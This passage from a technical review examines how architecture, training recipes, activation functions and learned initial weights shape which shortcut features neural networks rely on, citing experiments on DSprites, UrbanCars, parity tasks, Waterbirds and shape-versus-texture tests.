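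ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut in place of every other cue, and never used texture as a shortcut. Most of the other models behaved similarly, including AlexNet, a deeper and a wider ResNet, and DenseNet. The exception was a ResNet-50 with frozen ImageNet features, which used position less often and sometimes used hue instead. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch fitted the general pattern, so in this case pretraining mattered more than differences in architecture.

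Colour came first on DSprites partly because Scimeca and colleagues did not include position among the features they compared. Eulig and colleagues warn that their own ranking depends on the dataset and that their choice of classes was arbitrary. This matters because, in Wolff and Wolff's experiment, moving two colours closer together made the network less likely to use either.

A network's preference between two correlated cues can also change when the cues disagree in a small share of the training examples. When hue and shape always matched in training, ResNet-18 got no shapes right on test images where they conflicted. Its accuracy on shape rose to 98 percent when hue and shape did not match in 5 percent of the training examples.

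Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, repeated the diagonal test with 100 ResNet-18 networks per dataset. Every network followed colour on DSprites and ethnicity on UTKFace. On CelebA, which was new to this test, every network followed pale skin rather than an oval face. This is strong evidence that the preferred cue does not depend on the starting weights, but the study adds only one more convolutional architecture.

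The same experiment gives independent evidence of which cue ranks second. When the researchers rewarded the networks for disagreeing with each other on images that broke the correlation, some stopped relying on the leading cue. In the runs where the largest number switched, 13 of the 100 networks moved to scale on DSprites and only three to shape or orientation. On UTKFace, 36 moved to gender and two to age. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) also reports scale and gender as the next cues.

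In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels, whose position identified the class, to the images in four standard datasets. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all classified images with the patch almost perfectly and did much worse without it. The convolutional networks lost the least accuracy and the transformers the most. Convolution therefore makes location harder to use but not impossible, which supports the milder of the two statements by Geirhos and colleagues.

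The evidence that the architectures prefer the same shortcut is stronger than the evidence that they rely on it to different degrees. Suhail and Sethi measure reliance as the drop in accuracy when the patch is missing. An architecture that learns little from small datasets would show a large drop for that reason alone, and the measure does not correct for this.

The transformer is not always the network that relies most on a texture shortcut. Park and colleagues trained small networks to recognise digits filled with a texture that always matched the class. When they tested the networks on digits with conflicting textures, a convolutional network predicted the texture's class 90.1 percent of the time and the digit's 3.2 percent. A small attention-based network slightly favoured the digit, predicting its class 48.0 percent of the time and the texture's 40.1 percent. In a simpler task with four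 shapes and four textures, both kinds of network classified by texture about 90 percent of the time.

### One watermark, many networks

A shortcut in ImageNet lets us compare architectures on ordinary photographs. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, on four networks trained only on ImageNet.

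| Network | Type | Fall in overall accuracy | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 26.7 | 40 |
| RegNet | convolutional | 14.1 | 32 |
| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 8.7 | 34 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 6.2 | 34 |

Every network they tested had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. The networks' reliance on it differs by a factor of four when measured by the fall in overall accuracy, but hardly differs when measured by the rise in accuracy on cartons. The fall in overall accuracy is probably the less specific measure. In ResNet-50, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by only 7.6 points, so much of the 26.7-point fall must come from mistakes other than predicting "carton".

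Training methods also differ between networks. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, lost 14.8 points instead of 26.7. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares shape and texture preferences only within each model family because its transformers were trained with extra augmentation of this kind and its convolutional networks were not. The same caution applies to cases where families disagree, such as the parity features on which Paren compared fully connected networks with transformers.

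### Suppressing one of several shortcuts

In the DSprites experiment, networks relied on scale once colour was removed. Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied what happens when a training method suppresses one shortcut and leaves another in the data. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to tell urban cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). The background matches the type of car in 95 percent of the training images, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two matches are independent, so both cues are wrong in only 0.25 percent of images.

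A ResNet-50 trained normally used both shortcuts, unlike the networks that relied on colour alone. The table compares it with networks trained using group DRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever group of training images has the highest loss. The groups can be based on the background, the object or both. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in points, from the network's average on the training mix.

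| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background groups | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object groups | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppressing either shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. On ImageNet, training on images with altered textures likewise raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points.

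Methods that try to detect shortcuts automatically had the same trouble, because the network learned the two cues at different times. After one epoch of ordinary training, its answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of the validation images and the object in 60.6 percent. After two epochs, both figures were about 71 percent. EIIL, one of these methods, infers the groups from a partly trained network. Using the network from the first epoch, it reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points but raised the loss from misleading objects to 24.7. Using the network from the second epoch, the loss was 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

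The remaining shortcut can do more damage without gaining any weight, so these results do not necessarily mean that the network shifts its reliance to it. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this with a linear model in which each cue adds to the score when it is right and subtracts when it is wrong. With unlimited data and cues that err independently, a cue that is right with probability *u* contributes log(*u*/(1 − *u*)).

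Suppose the core feature is right 90 percent of the time and two shortcuts are each right 95 percent of the time. The core feature then contributes 2.20 to the score and each shortcut contributes 2.94. The table gives the scores when the core feature is right. A negative score means a wrong answer.

| Test images | Score using both shortcuts | Score with object suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | 8.09 | 5.14 |
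| Background misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Object misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 |

The background's weight stays at 2.94. While the network still used the object, the object and the core feature together outweighed a misleading background. Without the object, the core feature is too weak to outweigh it. The lowest score still improves, from −3.69 to −0.75, so suppressing one shortcut helps the worst group but hurts another.

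Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs where both the background and a watermark were shortcuts. Replacing the backgrounds at random during training stopped a pretrained ResNet-50 from using them. Its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3 to 93.5 percent, while its worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. The two accuracies changed in the same directions for a pretrained vision transformer.

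Shortcuts that support each other are also hard to detect one at a time. When Alavi trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in images containing eight shortcuts, changing any one of them rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's raw score found all eight.

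## Where architecture, training and initial weights change the choice

Small differences between architectures are easier to detect when researchers can adjust the difficulty and predictivity of features in small steps. Paren built such adjustable features in October 2026 to compare fully connected networks with transformers.

### Parities with hidden positions

Each feature is a string of *d* bits, of which only *k*, at hidden positions, matter. The feature's value is 1 if an odd number of those *k* bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is called a *k-parity*, and with *k* = 2 it is XOR. Suppose the string has four bits and the hidden positions are the first and third:

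| String | First and third bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0111 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Only the first and third bits affect the value, and changing either one alone flips it. Knowing just one of them does not help predict the value, so a network gains nothing from finding only one of the two hidden positions.

Paren always made half of the bits relevant. There are 6 ways to choose two positions out of four, 70 ways to choose four out of eight and 924 ways to choose six out of twelve, so longer strings make a feature less available. To lower a feature's predictivity, Paren changed one relevant bit in a chosen share of the examples, so that the feature indicated the wrong label in those examples.

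The fully connected network had three layers, and the transformer had three blocks and about 35 times as many parameters. Paren chose these sizes so that each network would learn some features and fail on others. The two also differed in learning rate and regularisation, so any difference in their results may not be due to architecture alone.

### One parity at a time

When trained for 10,000 steps with a single, perfectly predictive feature, the fully connected network learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more data. When every example was new, it learned 8-bit parities perfectly, 10-bit parities partly and 12-bit parities not at all.

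The table shows the transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit parity, in percent. In the last two columns, the number of training steps grows with the dataset, so the network sees each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
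| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The transformer memorised a training set of 2,400 examples within 10,000 steps. It could not fit 80,000 examples in that time, but with ten times as many steps it learned the parity perfectly. The more varied data had slowed training without lowering the accuracy the transformer could eventually reach. It also helped to train on a tenth of the data for most of the run and then on all of it.

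In Paren's experiments, fully connected networks learned more efficiently than transformers. One with about 2,000 parameters learned 18-bit parities from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits. Theory might suggest the opposite, because Han and Ghoshdastidar had proved in 2025 that a single attention head can find the hidden positions efficiently and a fully connected network with equivalent parameters cannot. Their proof concerns how the resources needed for learning grow with the size of the problem, so it can be correct without predicting which network does better on short strings.

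Theorems about how many distinct examples a learner needs also give no reason to expect extra examples to hurt, but they do not cover how quickly gradient descent learns from those examples. Paren suggests that attention needs a clear gradient signal to find the relevant positions and that varied data make the signal noisier, but the experiments did not test either claim.

When the feature was sometimes wrong, the fully connected network often memorised the exceptions, while the transformer was more likely to learn the underlying parity. The transformer performed better than the fully connected network under low predictivity but worse under low availability.

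### Competing parities

In the simplest competition between features, the two families mostly made the same choice, although that contrast suggests they should differ. One feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity of 0.5 to 1. With 80,000 or more examples, both families learned to use the better feature in every case. With less data, the transformer was slightly better at using the 8-bit feature when the other was unreliable, and the fully connected network was slightly better at learning the other feature when it was long but reliable.

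The families differed more when Paren combined five weak features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, with one perfect feature. A majority vote of the weak features would be right about 68 percent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both families usually failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. When each weak feature had only two bits, this happened only once the perfect feature had 14 or more. This is surprising, because easier shortcuts should make the networks less likely to learn the perfect feature. When every example was new, which made memorising impossible, the fully connected network improved but the transformer often got worse.

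In the last dataset, five features had 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits and predictivities of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent, respectively. Whenever one feature was wrong, all the shorter ones were wrong too, so a vote among the shorter features could not replace learning the longest. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78 percent accuracy, close to what the 8-bit feature alone would give, while the fully connected networks mostly memorised the data and did much worse. With more data, the fully connected networks overtook the transformers, which never fitted the training set completely. No network reached the 100 percent accuracy that the 12-bit core feature would give.

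### Why transformers avoid sensitive functions

Much of this pattern fits a known bias of transformers towards functions with low *sensitivity*. A function's sensitivity at one input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs.

| Function of *N* bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Value of the first bit | 1 |
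| Majority of all bits | on the order of √*N* |
| Parity of *k* hidden bits | *k* |
| Parity of all bits | *N* |

A 16-bit feature in Paren's experiments has a sensitivity of 8, while a constant answer has a sensitivity of zero.

The bias is present before training. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) drew random weights for transformers and for LSTMs, a type of gated recurrent network. When they drew the weights uniformly, the transformers computed low-sensitivity functions far more often than the LSTMs did. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

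Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the bias toward low-sensitivity functions to the shape of the loss landscape. A transformer can represent a highly sensitive function, but only with isolated weight settings. On long inputs, a tiny change to those weights tends to produce a function with much lower sensitivity.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many strings of sensitivity zero, where no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it have zero volume in parameter space. This is a precise version, for transformers, of the argument that networks prefer rules with larger regions of parameter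 space.

However, the theorem predicts little about short inputs. Hahn and Rofin point out that it also rules out learning the value of the first bit, which transformers learn well in practice. Layer normalisation usually includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, no transformer with fixed weights can recognise any non-constant function at every input length. These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we cannot use them to predict which of two features a transformer will learn from 20-bit inputs.

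### Where low sensitivity helps and where it misleads

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks can learn a rule when random flips corrupt the input bits but the labels stay correct. In one task, the label was the majority of 5 hidden bits out of 20 or 40. The researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on 2,000 examples at each noise level. At modest noise levels, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM. Transformers also learned a parity of 4 hidden bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs when the inputs were noisy.

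Parity, and majority over an odd number of bits, are unusual because the true rule is also the best rule for noisy inputs. This fails, for example, when the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. When the noisy input is 111, the chance that the original string was also 111 is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, so the best guess is 0. The best guess is also 0 for every other string, so the best rule for the noisy data is a constant with an average sensitivity of 0, compared with 0.75 for the true rule.

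Peters and colleagues found that transformers usually failed to learn random functions of a few bits from noisy inputs, even though their accuracy on noisy test data was close to the best possible. The failures were most common when the best rule for noisy inputs was less sensitive than the true function. Such a rule behaves like a shortcut because it works on held-out noisy data but fails on clean inputs. A statistically optimal classifier would make the same choice, so part of this failure is not shortcut bias in the strict sense. LSTMs also failed, although they lack the bias towards simple functions.

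In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested which of two perfectly predictive cues a network with a single attention layer learned. Each input was a list of tokens. One cue was a token that appeared with only one label, and the other was a majority among many common tokens. They measured sensitivity by replacing one token at random.

| Copies of the label's own token | Common tokens for and against the label | Less sensitive cue | Cue the network used |
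|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 2 | own token | own token |
| 1 | 12 and 5 | majority | majority |

In both cases, the network used the cue that was less sensitive to replacing a single token. In the first case, one replacement could overturn the 3 to 2 majority but could not remove all three copies of the label's own token. In the second, the 12 to 5 majority would survive any single replacement, but the only copy of the label's own token might not. The less sensitive cue also had the stronger signal. The label's own token appeared three times in the first case, where the majority's margin was one, and once in the second, where the margin was seven. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of sensitivity from that of signal strength, and it did not include other architectures.

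Vasudeva and colleagues added noise to one image patch at a time and counted how often the answer changed. Vision transformers were less sensitive than fully connected and convolutional networks, and on language tasks transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs. Low sensitivity need not favour the core feature, because a background covers many patches and an answer based on it can stay the same when any one of them is corrupted. By the same reasoning, transformers should rely less on a small patch, yet Suhail and Sethi's transformers seemed to rely on their white patch the most. The small datasets may explain that result.

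### Changing the activation function

The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, also affects which functions are simple for a network, as *Neural Redshift* showed for ReLU and tanh.

Parity shows how large the effect can be. Let *s* be the number of relevant bits that are 1. The label alternates as *s* increases, and so does cos(π*s*), which is 1 when *s* is even and −1 when *s* is odd. A single cosine unit with a weight of π on each relevant bit can therefore compute the parity of any number of bits. A ReLU unit has only one bend, so a network with one hidden layer needs about *k* of them to compute the parity of *k* bits. The number of units a rule requires can thus depend heavily on the activation function, though gradient descent may still fail to find the right weights for the cosine unit.

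*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* took this further by learning the activation function itself. Some of the learned activation functions made networks prefer complex functions instead of the usual simple ones. In cases where they steered a network towards a particular feature, the change came from the architecture, since the training images stayed the same.

In July 2026, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the method to transformers. A standard transformer has two main nonlinear parts, GeLU activations (a smooth relative of ReLU) and the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. They replaced both with adjustable curves and proceeded in two stages:

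1. They trained several transformers at once, with separate weights but shared curves. The weights learned from most of the data and the curves from a held-out part, so the curves could not adapt to one particular set of weights.
2. They froze the curves and trained new transformers from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

On addition and nested modular arithmetic, the new transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. The benefit mostly disappeared when the curves came from a different algorithmic task, and many of those curves did worse than the standard design. On a set of children's stories, the best curves changed next-token prediction accuracy by −0.1 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the network's size. Gains were larger on computer code than on ordinary English, and curves learned on one language dataset usually worked on the others.

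The standard transformer's biases therefore seem to suit language better than arithmetic. Teney and colleagues used small models and did not make features compete, so their results show that the nonlinearities affect how quickly a transformer learns a task, but do not show which shortcut it would learn.

### Initial weights that carry earlier learning

Random starting weights rarely changed the leading cue in the experiments on coloured shapes and faces. Starting weights shaped by earlier learning can have a much larger effect. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such weights could make up for differences between fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

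They used *meta-learning*, which trains the starting point itself:

1. Draw a task and a few labelled examples of it.
2. From the current starting weights, take one gradient step on those examples, with a separate step size for each weight.
3. Measure the error on other examples from the same task.
4. Adjust the starting weights and step sizes to reduce that error, then repeat with new tasks.

Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 networks. They tried 16 combinations of depth and width for each architecture, kept the best one for further training, and repeated this ten times.

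In the first task, objects varied in colour, shape, size and pattern, with two options for each. The network was given images of five labelled objects and had to infer the rule behind the labels. The second task was to sort handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets into 20 classes, with five examples of each. The table gives accuracy in percent. Networks that started with random weights took 200 training steps, and those that started with learned weights took one.

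| Architecture | Rules, random weights | Rules, learned weights | Characters, random weights | Characters, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 63.5 | 82.3 | 28.5 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional | 71.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 94.9 |
| LSTM | 71.5 | 84.9 | 8.3 | 26.0 |
| Transformer | 71.6 | 85.8 | 11.9 | 89.6 |

On the rules, learned weights reduced the gap between the best and worst architectures from 8.2 to 3.5 points. With 15 labelled objects, the gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points. On the characters, the transformer went from 62 points behind the convolutional network to 5 behind. The LSTM did not catch up, and the gap between the best and worst architectures grew from 65 to 69 points.

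Architecture mattered more when the earlier tasks were less like the new ones, because the convolutional design made up for some of what the earlier data lacked. When the starting weights came only from ancient alphabets, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 89.8 percent and the transformer's from 89.6 to 55.4 percent.

Learned starting weights can also bias a network towards the wrong answer. In a third task, networks had to infer a function of the form *x* mod *m* from noisy examples. Bencomo and colleagues learned the starting weights from values of *m* up to 20 and tested them on values from 21 to 40. Given 100 examples of a new function, networks with the learned weights had mean squared errors between 52 and 113. Networks with random weights did better after ten steps, with errors between 22 and 49. The LSTM with learned weights kept fitting curves like those it was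 trained on, even when a different function clearly fit the examples better.

These experiments measured accuracy, not which of several features a network used. They still make it harder to attribute a difference between two pretrained networks to their architectures, because the starting weights contain information from earlier data. The evidence on extractability after pretraining supports the same conclusion.

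### Transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds

A fair comparison of architectures on a shortcut benchmark should at least match the pretraining data. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) matched it for vision transformers and BiT, a family of ResNets. They pretrained the networks on either ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, or ImageNet-21k, with about ten times as many, then fine-tuned them on Waterbirds. The table compares two networks of similar size. Consistency is the share of correctly classified birds whose predicted class stays the same when the background changes.

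| Pretraining data | Network | Parameters (millions) | Worst-group accuracy (percent) | Consistency (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | Transformer | 21.8 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | Convolutional | 23.5 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-1k | Transformer | 21.8 | 46.7 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet-1k | Convolutional | 23.5 | 63.5 | 78.7 |

The transformer relied less on the background after pretraining on the larger dataset and more after pretraining on the smaller one. Comparing the architectures with only one of these datasets would have led to the wrong general conclusion.

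The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k were also trained with different data augmentation from those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so part of the transformer's 39-point fall may come from the augmentation. Worst-group accuracy depends both on how much a model relies on the background and on how well it recognises birds. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the best transformer led the best convolutional network by 8.8 points on worst-group accuracy but by only 1 point on consistency, so much of its advantage may come from recognising birds better.

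On CelebA, with grey hair as the label and gender as the shortcut, the best transformer reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1 percent, and the best convolutional network reached 89.8 percent. Both models had received the larger pretraining.

### The dispute over texture

The best-known claim that an architecture is biased towards a particular cue comes from Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 cue-conflict test, which used images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture.

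Burgert and colleagues object to how that comparison tested people as well as to its images. People answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape. Burgert and colleagues instead used written labels and suppressed one cue at a time. Twenty people and twelve networks sorted 800 ImageNet photographs into 16 categories.

Each image was cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the pieces were shuffled to suppress local shape. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

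| | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
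| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Suppressing local shape hurt performance the most for all twelve networks and the human participants, followed by suppressing texture and then colour. This order depends partly on how strongly each method suppresses its cue. But every network was tested on the same altered images, so their agreement suggests that the photographs and categories strongly influenced which cues mattered.

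The amount of harm varied widely, and much of the variation came from the training recipe. Between the two ResNet-50s, which share an architecture, modern training raised the score without local shape by 34 points. Moving from the modern ResNet-50 to the ViT added less than 2 points. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on blurred and cropped images changed the preference for shape more than the architecture did.

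Some of the training recipe's benefit may be specific to the test. Modern recipes often include augmentations that cut out parts of the training images, which could help a network handle shuffled pieces without changing how it uses shape in ordinary photographs.

The low scores of EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 suggest that architecture has some effect of its own. But none of these comparisons isolates architecture, because all the networks except the basic ResNet-50 were ready-made and differed in their training. CLIP, which came closest to the human scores, had learned to match images with captions. The larger transformers also had about three times as many parameters as most of the convolutional networks.

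The strongest evidence that the data matters comes from a second experiment, in which Burgert and colleagues trained one architecture, ResNet-50, with one basic recipe on three kinds of image. On everyday photographs, it relied most on local shape. On medical images, it depended more on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour. On aerial and satellite images, it was the most sensitive to the loss of texture. The main results for photographs came from networks pretrained on ImageNet, but networks trained from scratch on photographs also relied heavily on local shape.

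These differences may not reflect shortcut bias, because the cues are not equally informative in the three kinds of image. Fields and residential areas differ in texture, and some diagnoses depend on colour, so a statistically optimal classifier would also weight the cues differently in each. Measuring how much of the change comes from availability would require holding each cue's predictivity fixed across the three kinds, which natural datasets do not allow.
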